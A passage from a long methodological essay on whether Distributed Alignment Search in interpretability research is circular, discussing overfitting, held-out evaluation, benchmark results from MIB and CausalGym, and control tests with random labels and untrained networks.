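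They regard selecting voxels as a special case of weighting them, with a weight of one for selected voxels and zero for the rest. A learned direction is a weighting of neurons, so DAS has even more freedom than the voxel selection had. But scans contain noise, so the selected voxels may have had no connection with the picture or the judgement. By contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that observations of a neural network are exact and experiments on it are perfectly reproducible. If a swap reverses the verdict on a pair of reviews, it does so every time anyone runs that pair, and the reversal is a real effect of the swap. The researcher may still be wrong to generalise to other pairs, or to conclude that the network normally works this way.

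### Finding where a part is, and showing that it exists

John Worrall's account of prediction and accommodation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, helps clarify what a DAS score supports. The wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light, but physicists can calculate it from the bright and dark bands the light makes after passing through two slits. Worrall holds that the bands then support the theory with that wavelength filled in, but only if the wave theory itself has independent support.

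For DAS, the general theory is that the network stores some variable in a linear subspace, and training finds which one. If we already have good reason to think that such a subspace exists, trusting DAS to find it is no more circular than trusting the ruler. If we don't, we have to use the score as evidence both that the subspace exists and of where it is. I think Worrall's condition is slightly too strict here, because the search can fail. If a single direction fits thousands of varied pairs, that is some evidence for the general theory. A good fit is weaker evidence when the subspace takes up half the hidden state, because a subspace that large could fit the pairs much more easily.

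Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which means fitting the accidents of the data along with the general pattern. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor builds her theory from part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator sees all of it first. If both arrive at the same theory, Penny's successful predictions don't make it any better supported. Her predictions matter when we can't inspect the theories, because their success is then a sign that she hasn't overfitted. Similarly, if DAS and a simple difference of averages produced exactly the same direction, it would be odd to trust that direction only when told that it came from the averages.

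When we can inspect the theories, Hitchcock and Sober recommend a formula from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. It takes the best fit that a family of hypotheses can achieve, measured as a log-likelihood, and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. A subspace of *k* dimensions in a hidden state of *d* dimensions has *k*(*d* − *k*) adjustable parameters. For Alpaca's price checks, a subspace with 5% of the 4,096 dimensions has about 800,000. Wu and colleagues had 20,000 training pairs with yes-or-no answers, and going from guessing to giving every correct answer with certainty would raise the log-likelihood by only about 14,000. By this formula, even a perfect score could not have justified the subspace. That is surely too harsh, since Akaike's estimate assumes plenty of data for each parameter, and large trained systems often do well on new examples with less. But it shows why a high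 score on the training pairs shouldn't reassure anyone much.

### Could passing be what makes it a part?

A more radical answer to the critic is that if being relevant to a mechanism just means passing Craver's test of mutual manipulability, then a subspace that passes is relevant however researchers found it. Similarly, being a proof just means that every step follows by the rules, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician found the proof by years of thought, by luck, or by having a computer try millions of combinations of steps.

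DAS does well on this reading. Craver's two clauses about manipulation only require that some change of the right kind exists, and searching is a good way to find one. A single successful swap nearly satisfies both clauses. It changes the output, which it could not do if the base and source had the same value along the direction, so that value must also depend on the input. The swap also helps to meet the later matching condition, because the inserted value comes from a real input.

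But Craver and colleagues treat manipulability only as evidence of relevance, so on their view a subspace can pass the test without being relevant, just as a person can test positive for a disease without having it. A doctor who screens a thousand people and follows up only the positives has to consider how often the test is wrong, and so does a researcher who keeps only the subspaces that pass.

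Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a related distinction for interpretability. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's internal steps. IIA is stricter than ordinary behavioural faithfulness because it compares outputs under interventions, but it still compares only outputs, so the steps in between could differ from the model's.

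The critic and the defender of DAS could therefore agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether the method is circular. Searching for a subspace that passes the test is harmless if passing is the definition of being part of the mechanism, but if passing is only evidence, the search affects how strong that evidence is. Treating it as evidence seems better suited to interpretability, because researchers usually want to know how a network reaches its output without intervention. Adopting the definition wouldn't remove the whole problem, because the training score would still be only evidence that a subspace passes. Craver's clauses concern the conditions relevant to whatever we want explained, which might be film reviews in general, and a subspace that works on 500 training pairs but not on other reviews doesn't pass under those conditions.

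### Candidates that nobody listed

The source of the candidates also matters. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. A researcher can test all of them, report every result, and account for the about seven useless heads that would pass at the usual 5% threshold. Kriegeskorte and colleagues note that neuroscientists can likewise avoid selection by reporting results for the whole brain image and correcting for the number of tests, even with around 100,000 voxels.

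Even the two-neuron network has infinitely many directions, one for every angle. Neighbouring directions have almost the same effect, so it would be absurd to count each one as a separate test, but there is no obvious smaller number to correct for. Researchers could go back to testing neurons and heads, which are defined by the architecture before any experiment, but they would miss a lot because, as Williams and colleagues say, these components often don't correspond to anything with a clear function.

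With a learned subspace, researchers use the interchange test both to pick one candidate out of a continuum and to decide whether that candidate belongs to the mechanism. Before training, nobody had any reason to single out this subspace. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* (2022) explains why that is a problem. After a search, someone could present the result as a hypothesis with no adjustable parameters, such as "the variable lies along exactly this direction". Because it would also fit the data extremely well, it would get a very good score under Akaike's formula, even though the adjusting had been done during the search. The paper concludes that we can balance fit against simplicity only among hypotheses that we have some reason to consider apart from the current data. For a learned direction, that reason would have to come from something other than the swaps used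 in training.

### Is a direction a part at all?

It isn't obvious that a direction meets the parthood clause in Craver's original criterion. We could take twice the firing rate of a worm's touch neuron and subtract the firing rate of one of its motor neurons. The result is a definite quantity and might predict what the worm will do, but most of us would hesitate to call it a part of the worm. A direction that mixes two neurons gives the same sort of quantity.

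Directions also overlap in a way that parts usually don't. Craver and colleagues endorse David Lewis's principle that causes and effects must be events that don't overlap. In the two-neuron network, changing the first neuron while holding the second fixed also changes the value along the diagonal, so the neurons and the diagonal can't all be separate parts of one mechanism. We could count either the two neurons as the parts, or the diagonal and the direction perpendicular to it, but then whether the diagonal is a part depends on our choice of axes.

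A network's weights may give some reason to prefer one set of axes over another. Later layers typically begin by computing weighted sums of the hidden state, and each weighted sum measures the state's value along some direction. A direction defined by the weights in this way is more plausibly a part of the mechanism than an arbitrary mixture of neurons is.

Craver and colleagues argue that the clause can be dropped because, if the whole is just the collection of everything involved in the behaviour, a relevant part trivially belongs to it. They also accept that some mechanisms have no well-defined body, such as the scattering of light that makes the sky blue. In their terms, we could say that the part is the entire layer, which is clearly a part of the network, and that having a certain value along the direction is one of the layer's activities. But to apply their matching condition, we have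 to know when two activities are of the same kind, and they admit that they have no account of this. A layer has a value along every direction at once, so we would still need a reason to treat one of those values as a separate activity.

Perhaps the best defence is to stop comparing directions with visible parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the variables in a network's computation as unseen entities that researchers must posit and discover, like subatomic particles. On this view, a direction can be one of these variables even though nothing in the architecture marks it out. But physicists believe in particles because many different kinds of experiment support their existence, and a direction has much less support if the only evidence for it is that it passes the test used to find it.

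### Four ways to pass wrongly

*Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022), a post on Mayo's blog Error Statistics, makes the general point that we have no evidence for a claim if we have done little or nothing to rule out the ways it could be false. In some cases the subspace is right and only its label is wrong. Williams and colleagues distinguish a representation's vehicle, which is the thing in the network that carries information, from its content, which is what the information is about. When Geiger and colleagues found that BERT's supposed implication subspace held the identities of words, they had found a vehicle but had at first mistaken its content. In the following cases, the score is misleading about the subspace itself:

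- It fits the sample. The swap gives the predicted outputs on the training pairs because of accidental features of those pairs, and doesn't work on others.
- The alignment map does the computation. Suppose a network stores two objects but never compares them. A flexible enough map could work out whether they are equal, swap that result, and convert it back into a pair of objects with the desired relation. The swap would work on new pairs too, although the network has no equality variable. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give an analogy for a related problem with classifiers trained to read information from hidden states. If someone throws block letters into a pond, a sufficiently powerful device might recover the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word.
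- The swap acts through a route that the network doesn't use. It may push the hidden state along a direction that hardly varies on real inputs but would affect the output if it did. The output then changes as predicted, on new pairs as well and with nothing more elaborate than a rotation, while on ordinary inputs the information reaches the output some other way.
- The objective enlarges the effect. The subspace may overlap with a real part, but gradient descent also tilts it towards anything else that brings the output closer to the prediction. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B, and used the difference between A and a third condition to locate it. They found the region, but its activity appeared significantly higher in A than in B in 20 of 100 simulations, where a sound test would have given about five. Millière and Buckner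 mention Goodhart's law in connection with AI benchmarks: a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Here the score may exaggerate how much the part does even though the part is real.

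## What does success on unseen examples rule out?

A subspace that merely fits its training pairs should fail on other pairs, so researchers usually train the subspace on one set of pairs and calculate the IIA on another. Geiger and colleagues instead scored each rotation on its training pairs in their original results.

How much this matters depends on how freely the subspace can adapt to the pairs. Listing *k* directions in a hidden state of *d* dimensions takes *kd* numbers, but *k*² of those are redundant because many sets of directions span the same subspace and the swap depends only on the subspace. This leaves *k*(*d* − *k*) adjustable parameters. The largest subspace in the equality network, with 16 of 32 dimensions, had 256 parameters. In BERT, a subspace with 256 of 768 dimensions has 131,072 parameters.

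In a yes-or-no task, each training pair adds one requirement, that the output fall on the correct side. If there are far more parameters than requirements, the search may be able to satisfy them all, whatever they are, as a curve with ten coefficients can pass through any ten points. The search for the first object's identity failed in the equality network, but it had so few parameters that it had little chance of fitting a wrong hypothesis, so we can't infer that a wrong hypothesis would also fail in BERT.

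In one version of the model, the search for the carry in four-digit addition used a subspace with 2,137 of 4,096 dimensions, which gives 4.2 million parameters for 1,024 training pairs. With so many parameters, even a perfect score on those pairs would have been weak evidence that the subspace was a real part of the mechanism. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* therefore relies on 64 pairs that the search had not used. The swap usually failed on them, although it needed to change only one digit of the model's ordinary answer.

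Some later papers define the score as performance on unseen examples. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, for example, defines interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as accuracy on new intervention data.

### Choosing a subspace also uses up data

Wu and colleagues trained the rotation on 20,000 pairs from their Alpaca data. Every 200 training steps they scored it on 200 other pairs, and they kept the version that scored best. They then tested that version on 1,000 further pairs.

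The last set is necessary because the best score on the 200 pairs is likely to be inflated by luck. If a subspace gives the predicted answer 90% of the time in general, its score on 200 pairs will typically be off by about two percentage points, and keeping the best-scoring version favours scores that are too high.

The same bias occurs if researchers pick the best run or layer by its final score, as Wu and colleagues did. In their case it is too small to matter much. With 1,000 test pairs, choosing the best of 500 equally good subspaces would add about three points to a score of 90%, whereas the lower-limit model beat a random rotation by 40 points.

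Even if each team keeps its test pairs separate, many teams trying many methods on one public test set will eventually find something that scores well on it by chance. To guard against this, the *MIB* benchmark has four sets for each task: one for training, one for tuning, a public test set for quick experiments, and a private test set. To get a score on the private set, researchers have to upload their features and the sites where they apply them.

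### New in what respect?

"Unseen" covers a wide range of cases. These are roughly in order of difficulty:

| What is new | Example | What a subspace might depend on that this would expose |
|---|---|---|
| The pairing | Two familiar reviews that no training pair combined | Particular combinations of inputs |
| The entities | Names, cities or prices that were not in the training pairs | Particular words or numbers |
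| The wording | The same question in another sentence frame | A fixed phrase or position |
| The instruction | A request for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no" | Particular output words |
| The construction | The same grammatical property in another type of sentence | One type of sentence |

Testing on new pairs of sentences can be a very weak test if the sentences themselves appeared in training. Ten sentences make 90 ordered pairs, so a researcher can hold out half the pairs and still train on every sentence. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, a 2026 preprint, Tanyel and Ayvaz report that six of their sentiment tasks each draw all their pairs from between 10 and 21 sentences. In a few grammar tasks, up to 8 of the 50 test pairs were also in the training set. They rebuilt the two worst-affected tasks without the overlap and reached the same conclusion about the learned direction in 25 of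 28 cases, so the overlap had little effect on those two tasks.

*MIB* is much stricter in its name-completion task, in which a model continues sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The task's four sets of examples share no sentence templates, first names, objects or places. If "Mary" and "store" appear in the training set, they don't appear in the test set, so a subspace that depends on those words can't use them to pass.

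Failure on a harder test is also harder to interpret. A network might use one mechanism for questions and another for relative clauses. A subspace found on questions would then fail on relative clauses even if it were a real part of the first mechanism. Failure on new pairs of the same kind is stronger evidence against the original claim, since that claim was about pairs of that kind.

### Changing Alpaca's instructions

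Wu and colleagues ran several of these harder tests. In the first, they trained a new rotation for the lower-limit model with the price range fixed at $5.49 to $8.49, then changed the range to $2.51 to $5.51 without retraining it. The IIA was 94% on the old range and 95% on the new one, about the same as Alpaca's own accuracy on each.

This is good evidence that the subspace doesn't just separate prices above $5.49 from prices below it. A subspace trained on a single range could have passed on that range that way, without representing the comparison with the stated limit. It would then have treated $4 as too low, although $4 is above the new limit. Both ranges are three dollars wide, so the test is weaker evidence about whether the subspace would still work with a different width.

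Another test added irrelevant sentences before the instruction. GPT-4 wrote twenty of these, including "Koalas start each day with a long nap." The best IIA for the two-limit model fell only from 86% to 83%. The added sentences also moved the price later in the prompt, so the subspace can't have depended much on the price's exact position.

The most informative test asked Alpaca to say "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". The best IIA was again 83%, and subspaces at most sites still worked, but those in the top few layers at the last token did noticeably worse. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca merges the result of the price check with the choice of output word only near the end. A high score at one of those late sites could therefore come from a subspace that pushes the model towards the word "yes", regardless of what "yes" means in the prompt, and testing on new prices would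 not have revealed this.

They also tried 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answers incorrectly. The IIA was 71%, and the pattern of scores across sites resembled the original one (a correlation of 0.84). They take this as a sign that Alpaca uses the same mechanism and narrowly misses the right answer. The 71% is hard to judge because Alpaca starts from the wrong answer on all these prompts, so a swap that did nothing would still match the prediction whenever the swap was supposed to reverse the correct answer. The similar pattern across sites is better evidence that the mechanism is the same.

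These tests make it very unlikely that the subspace was an accident of the training pairs, but they all concern one model deciding whether a price lies in a range.

### DAS and its rivals in *MIB*

*MIB* allows a broader comparison. One of its tasks uses multiple-choice questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four lettered options. The hypothesis is that a model first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter.

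Suppose the correct option is fourth in the base input and second in the source input, and the two inputs label their options with different letters. If a swap replaces only the position, the model should answer with the second letter from the base input, whereas if it replaces the letter itself, the model should answer with the second letter from the source. A subspace that just copies the source's answer will therefore fail the test for position.

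*MIB* fitted each method's features on training data before scoring them. The table gives IIA as a percentage, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | Sparse autoencoder | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, Gemma-2 2B | 79 (96) | 56 (76) | 55 (74) | 48 (57) | 43 (69) |
| Position of the answer, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 76 (96) | 57 (100) | 53 (100) | – | 42 (95) |
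| Position of the answer in school science questions, Gemma-2 2B | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| Continent of a city, Gemma-2 2B | 75 (84) | 63 (65) | 63 (65) | 64 (70) | 48 (64) |
| Carry in two-digit addition, Llama-3.1 8B | 52 (66) | 52 (64) | 47 (61) | 41 (60) | 35 (46) |
| Carry in two-digit addition, Gemma-2 2B | 31 (37) | 33 (45) | 33 (45) | 32 (46) | 30 (36) |

DAS averaged 76% on new questions, nearly 20 points above the next method, even though it has the most freedom to fit accidents of the training data. The set of questions about coloured objects has only 110 training examples, each with a few altered versions. A hidden state in Qwen-2.5 0.5B has 896 numbers, so even a single direction has 895 adjustable parameters. Judging by parameter count alone, we would have expected DAS to fail badly on new questions. Gradient descent evidently memorises less than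 the parameters allow, at least when there is a general pattern to find.

*MIB* says that DAS "consistently achieves the best results", which slightly overstates its performance. In Qwen-2.5, neurons and principal components both reached 100% at their best layer, compared with 96% for DAS. DAS also had no clear advantage on addition. *MIB* describes Gemma's scores for the carry as no better than chance and Llama's as showing only faint signs of success. It suggests that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that a linear subspace can't isolate.

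The addition results show that a hypothesis can fail the benchmark. DAS had 34,400 training examples for addition, about 300 times as many as for the coloured objects, and still found no carry subspace that worked well.

### A shift that every example shares

Success on new examples can show that a swap has a stable effect, but not that the network produces the same effect by the same route when nobody intervenes. For example, a lift engineer's key opens the doors on every floor, including floors the engineer has never visited, but the doors don't normally open that way for passengers.

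Tanyel and Ayvaz make this precise with a simple decomposition. Write *e*(*d*) for the effect of swapping along a direction *d* on pairs about one particular entity, such as a city. It has two components:

*e*(*d*) = *s*(*d*) + *r*(*d*)

Here *s* is the average effect over all entities, and *r* is how far this entity's effect differs from that average. Training can pick a direction whose *r* happens to be large for the training cities. On new cities drawn from the same population, *r* averages zero, so held-out scoring removes what is specific to the training cities and leaves only *s*.

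But *s* includes everything the entities have in common. For example, suppose a swap moves the output by 5.5 units on the training cities. Of these, 2 come from information the network uses, 3 come from the learned direction pushing the output equally for every city, and 0.5 comes from a chance fit to the training cities. On new cities the effect will be about 5. Because the drop is small, a researcher might attribute the remaining 5 to information the network uses, although more than half of it comes from the push common to every city.

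They tested this by comparing the learned effect with the total effect, which is how far the output moves when the whole input changes from base to source. They measured it at the readout, where patching the whole state produces exactly the total effect. Intervening on a single direction can produce a larger effect if changing the rest of the hidden state would have moved the output back toward its base value, so a larger effect doesn't show that the direction isolates the variable more cleanly. If the excess came from overfitting, it should disappear on new examples.

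Learned directions usually moved the output further than the total effect even on examples they had not been trained on. In a two-name version of the name-completion task, the direction that DAS learned did this on new sentence templates in all 13 models. The two names stayed the same, so a direction that favours one over the other could carry over to any template. On RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about entities such as cities and Nobel laureates, the same happened on test prompts in 223 of 224 cases. (A case is one task in one model, and this count includes only cases where some direction could exceed the total effect.) On grammar tasks whose training and test sentences shared no strings, it happened in 172 of 196 cases.

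Larger changes between the training and test data did make a difference. When the test sentences used a different grammatical construction, the best direction the researchers could find on the training pairs still exceeded the total effect in only 97 of 210 cases. When they trained on film reviews and tested on another sentiment template, it did so in 60 of 121. Where it was still possible to exceed the total effect, DAS nearly always did, in 90 of the 97 cases and 54 of the 60.

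Even a hard test may remove some of the genuine effect and leave some of the excess. The typical learned effect fell to 0.45 of the total effect with a new construction and to 0.83 with a new sentiment template. A direction could have reached 0.45 by keeping its common push and losing much of the information it carried, and we can't tell from the score alone which part shrank.

These results come from a preprint, and Tanyel and Ayvaz tested on held-out templates only at the readout. The argument about shared effects applies at any site, but they haven't measured how much of a learned effect remains on new templates deeper in the network.

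*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) uses DAS to study how language models track what holds in different mental spaces, a linguists' term for contexts such as a belief or a story. It presents two results as evidence that its subspaces do more than fit their training data. First, a subspace trained on one type of context also works on others. Second, subspaces for reporting a fact and for reasoning with it show a double dissociation, meaning that each affects its own kind of answer much more than the other.

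Transfer between types of context is a demanding test of stability, but an artificial push that works the same way in every type would also pass it. The double dissociation is harder to explain with a single push, which should affect reporting and reasoning alike. But the researchers trained each subspace on its own kind of answer, so gradient descent could have found a separate artificial push for each.

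## Would the search also succeed on arbitrary labels or an untrained network?

A subspace that works on new examples is still weak evidence for a real part of the mechanism if the search would have found a similar one in a network without that part. Researchers can test this by running the search with arbitrary labels, on a network with random weights, or with a high-level model they know is wrong. If the search still scores well, its score on the real task is partly due to its flexibility.

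The use of arbitrary answers comes from earlier research on probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from a network's hidden states without changing them. Probes raise much the same worry as DAS, because an accurate probe may have found something the network computed, or may have learned to compute it itself.

### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language model. The probe receives the hidden state for one word and chooses among 45 tags, such as plural noun or past-tense verb. To find out how much a probe could learn by itself, they also gave it a control task, in which they assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag. If "ran" is assigned tag 17, the correct answer for "ran" is 17 in every sentence of both the training and test data.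 Because the tags are assigned without regard to grammar, a probe can only do well by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

They call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
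| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate, but the large neural network also learned nearly all the random tags, so it could have reached 97% largely by memorising which words are nouns and which are verbs. Dropout, a standard way to stop networks from overfitting, didn't reliably make such probes more selective. Testing on new sentences doesn't reveal the memorisation, because the probe can reuse the memorised tags in any new sentence made of familiar words.

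All this depends on keeping each word's tag fixed. If each occurrence of a word got a new random tag, the training data would hold no information about the test tags, and every probe, whatever its size, would score at chance on new sentences. Selectivity would then be accuracy minus a constant, so it would rank probes exactly as accuracy does. The two versions are easy to confuse. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, which fits both versions.

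Even with fixed tags, a control task measures only one kind of flexibility. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a look-up table can solve it. The table returns the tag each word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. If 5% of the test words were new and the most common tag was wrong for 85% of those, the table would be right about 96% of the time with no learned parameters.

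The control score also depends on the network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially for all three kinds of probe when an untrained model replaced the trained one. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of two ELMo layers is consistent with this. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), and they suggest that probes can identify words more easily from the first layer. Low selectivity may therefore mean that a hidden state identifies words clearly, not necessarily that the probe is too powerful.

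### Three controls for DAS

DAS needs more than one control because its score depends on the answers, the network and the hypothesis.

| Control | What the researcher changes | What a high score would show |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary labels | The answers that the swap should produce | The search can make the network give answers unrelated to the task |
| Random weights | The network | The search can get the predicted behaviour out of parts that no training has shaped |
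| Wrong high-level model | The hypothesis | The search can fit a computation that the network doesn't perform |

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, used the arbitrary-label control. CausalGym is a benchmark of 29 grammar tasks, which they ran on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One task has pairs such as "The author near the senators", which should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators", which should continue with "are". DAS learns one direction from 400 pairs so that swapping the value along it changes the verb, and Arora and colleagues measure the effect on 100 other pairs. They use the log odds ratio,

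log [ (*p*(*y*_b) / *p*(*y*_s)) × (*p*′(*y*_s) / *p*′(*y*_b)) ]

where *y*_b and *y*_s are the base's and the source's answers, *p* is the model's probability before the swap and *p*′ its probability afterwards. If "is" was four times as likely as "are" before the swap, and "are" is four times as likely as "is" after it, the odds have changed by a factor of 16 and the effect is 2.8. An effect of 0 means that the swap left the odds alone.

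For the control task they keep the sentences but replace one answer with "dog" and the other with "give". DAS now has to find a direction that shifts the odds between "dog" and "give" when the subject changes from singular to plural. A model has no reason to contain a mechanism for this. Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control task, and these are the averages over all 29 tasks for six of the nine models:

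| Pythia model | DAS | Linear probe | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 70 million | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
| 410 million | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| 1 billion | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 2.8 billion | 2.57 | 4.15 | 3.31 |
| 6.9 billion | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

DAS had by far the largest effects before the subtraction, but its selectivity was 53% to 75% lower than its effect across models. In all six models with at least 160 million parameters, the direction from a linear probe was more selective than the one from DAS. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's outputs during training.

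CausalGym also mentions that its control could not copy Hewitt and Liang's design exactly, and the difference affects what the control shows. The sentences still fall into the same two classes, singular and plural, and only the answers are arbitrary. The search can therefore use whatever the model stores about number, and only has to attach a new output to it. A high control score shows that DAS can connect a real distinction to an output the model would never give, but not that DAS can invent the distinction. To test that, a researcher would have to assign nouns to the two classes at random, so that "author" and "senators" might both call for "dog".

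The control also penalizes methods less if they never see the outputs. A probe learns to separate singular from plural sentences, so renaming the answers doesn't change its direction, and its control effect is however much that direction happens to shift the model toward "dog" or "give". In some places the shift presumably goes the wrong way, which would explain why the probe's selectivity is higher than its effect at every model size.

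Whole-state patching, which copies the entire hidden state, is a useful comparison because it involves no search. *Whose Effect Is It?*, by Tanyel and Ayvaz, uses CausalGym's published figures to divide the selectivity of DAS by that of whole-state patching. The median ratio over tasks ranged from 0.52 to 1.70 across model sizes. It was above 1 only for the models with 14 and 31 million parameters, so at the other seven sizes DAS was no more selective than whole-state patching on the median task. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the released CausalGym code passes the base and source positions to its interventions in swapped order, which matters on 19 of the 29 tasks. Correcting this raised the effects of the probes and of the difference of averages, so the published selectivities may need correcting too.

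### Searching a network that has learned nothing

Geiger and colleagues tested an untrained network in the paper that introduced DAS. They gave the small equality network random weights, so it performed at chance, and trained only the rotation. The input was four objects of four numbers each. They found that IIA stayed near 50% when the hidden layers were narrow, and rose when the layers were many times wider than the 16-number input. It reached 64% with layers 256 times as wide as the input, according to Sheng's 2026 blog post *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*.

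Width helps because even an untrained neuron computes a random weighted sum of its inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. A single neuron hardly tracks whether two objects match, but a well-chosen mixture of thousands can do so roughly, and the random connections to later layers give the search many ways to turn that mixture into an answer. Geiger and colleagues take the result as a sign that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. DAS also has no single false-pass rate, since the rate depends on the network's width. The 64% doesn't carry over directly to language models, which have wide hidden states but also have to store far more than four objects in them.

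Arora and colleagues tested DAS on two grammar tasks throughout the training of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model and found an effect at every stage, including before training began. They note that Wu and colleagues had already found substantial effects with their own variant of DAS, both in an untrained model and with irrelevant answer words.

This is less surprising given that, in one of the two tasks, the sentences differ in whether they begin with "No" or "The", and an untrained model already has different hidden states for different words. The search only needs to find a direction along which these states differ and which also changes the output. The log odds ratio detects any shift in the odds, even one that leaves the model's most probable next word unchanged. The target is always the source sentence's own answer, so the swap never has to combine two facts. A high IIA on a task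 with two separate variables is much harder to get by accident.

### Randomising BERT layer by layer

Geiger and colleagues didn't test the search on an untrained BERT, although a subspace with 256 of 768 dimensions gives the search a great deal of freedom. Sheng first repeated the original experiment at layer 9 with 24,000 training pairs, and got an IIA of 0.872, 0.892 and 0.952 from three random starts. When Sheng used random weights throughout the network, the IIA was 0.360, 0.385 and 0.393 for subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions.

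Sheng then replaced the trained weights with random ones from the output downwards. These are the main steps, all compared with the best of the three original runs:

| Parts with random weights | Score on the task itself | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.952 |
| Output classifier | 0.760 | 0.947 |
| Output classifier and layer 11 | 0.333 | 0.682 |
| Everything from layer 10 up | 0.333 | 0.699 |
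| Everything from layer 9 up | 0.333 | 0.551 |
| Everything from layer 8 up | 0.333 | 0.517 |
| Everything from layer 7 up | 0.333 | 0.350 |
| The whole network | 0.333 | 0.339 |

The floor near 0.33 fits macro-F1 better than accuracy. Sheng compares it with a chance level of 0.50 and describes the untrained network as well below chance. But if the two answers are equally common, a network that always gives the same answer is right half the time, so an accuracy of 0.34 would be odd. The F1 score for one answer combines how often the network is right when it gives that answer with how often it gives that answer when it should. A network that always answers "implies" has an F1 of 0.667 for "implies" and 0 for the other answer, and macro-F1 is the average, 0.333.

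Sheng reports the task score as an F1, and its floor is exactly this number. The IIA figures were probably calculated the same way, though Sheng doesn't confirm this in the post. If so, the untrained network did no worse than chance and gave nearly the same answer whatever the search swapped. Either way, the gap between 0.952 and the floor is large, which is good evidence that DAS didn't produce the BERT result from the geometry of a 768-dimensional space alone.

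Sheng treats the decline down the table as a further success, since it shows that DAS depends on what BERT has learned, but the middle rows are less reassuring. With the classifier and layer 11 randomised, the network gives the same answer to every ordinary input, so it can't be using any subspace to do the task. Yet the search reached 0.68, and 0.70 with layer 10 randomised as well. (This assumes that Sheng trained a new rotation for each row, as the purpose of the test requires.) Layer 9 still holds what the trained layers below it computed, and the search found a way to carry some of that through the random layers to the output. In the row above, the swap produced the predicted answer more often than the network got its own task right, 0.947 against 0.760.

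Testing the search on a completely untrained network may make it seem more reliable than it is. Training fills the hidden states with useful information, such as the identities of words, and the search can use this information even where the later layers don't. In BERT, a network that kept its trained layers up to layer 9 and had the rest randomised scored roughly twice as high as a fully random one. A partly randomised network is probably the better guide to how often DAS passes wrongly in a trained network.

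### Arbitrary and plausible hypotheses

Sheng also kept the trained BERT and changed the target. Randomly permuting the correct answers among the pairs gave an IIA of 0.507. Using a high-level model with two random yes-or-no variables, unconnected to the sentences, gave an IIA of 0.503.

These are the weak kind of control, because the labels follow no rule that could carry over to new pairs. If Sheng scored the subspaces on new pairs, any search, however flexible, would be expected to score about 0.50. The training loss is more informative. It ended at 680 for the permuted answers and 2,373 for the random variables, compared with 77 for the real task. With more than five adjustable parameters per training pair, the search might have been able to memorise the arbitrary answers, but it didn't come close in five passes through the data. This agrees with the *MIB* results, where DAS memorised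 far less than its parameters seemed to allow.

The test would have been harder if each word had kept a fixed random label, as in Hewitt and Liang's control. A search could then have succeeded on new pairs of familiar words by finding where BERT stores word identities. It might well have done so, since BERT's supposed implication subspace turned out to hold those identities.

Sheng acknowledges testing only obviously wrong hypotheses and suggests more plausible ones for future work. Geiger and colleagues had already compared plausible alternatives, with mixed results. The hypothesis about the first object's identity failed in the equality network, but in BERT the hypothesis that a subspace stores the identity of one word scored at least 88% at every layer and subspace size they tried.

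BERT does seem to store word identities, so the high score for word identity doesn't necessarily mean the search is too flexible. This makes plausible hypotheses awkward to use as controls. If one scores well, the search may be too flexible or the network may really contain that variable, and a researcher can only tell which by already knowing how the network works. As Tanyel and Ayvaz mention, some benchmarks provide this knowledge by using networks compiled or trained to follow a known algorithm.

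Even without such knowledge, comparing plausible hypotheses is useful, as it was for Alpaca's price check. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that when one explanation has a high IIA, an incompatible one can have a high IIA too. The best hypothesis tested may also be worse than one that nobody considered.

### How many untrained networks are enough?

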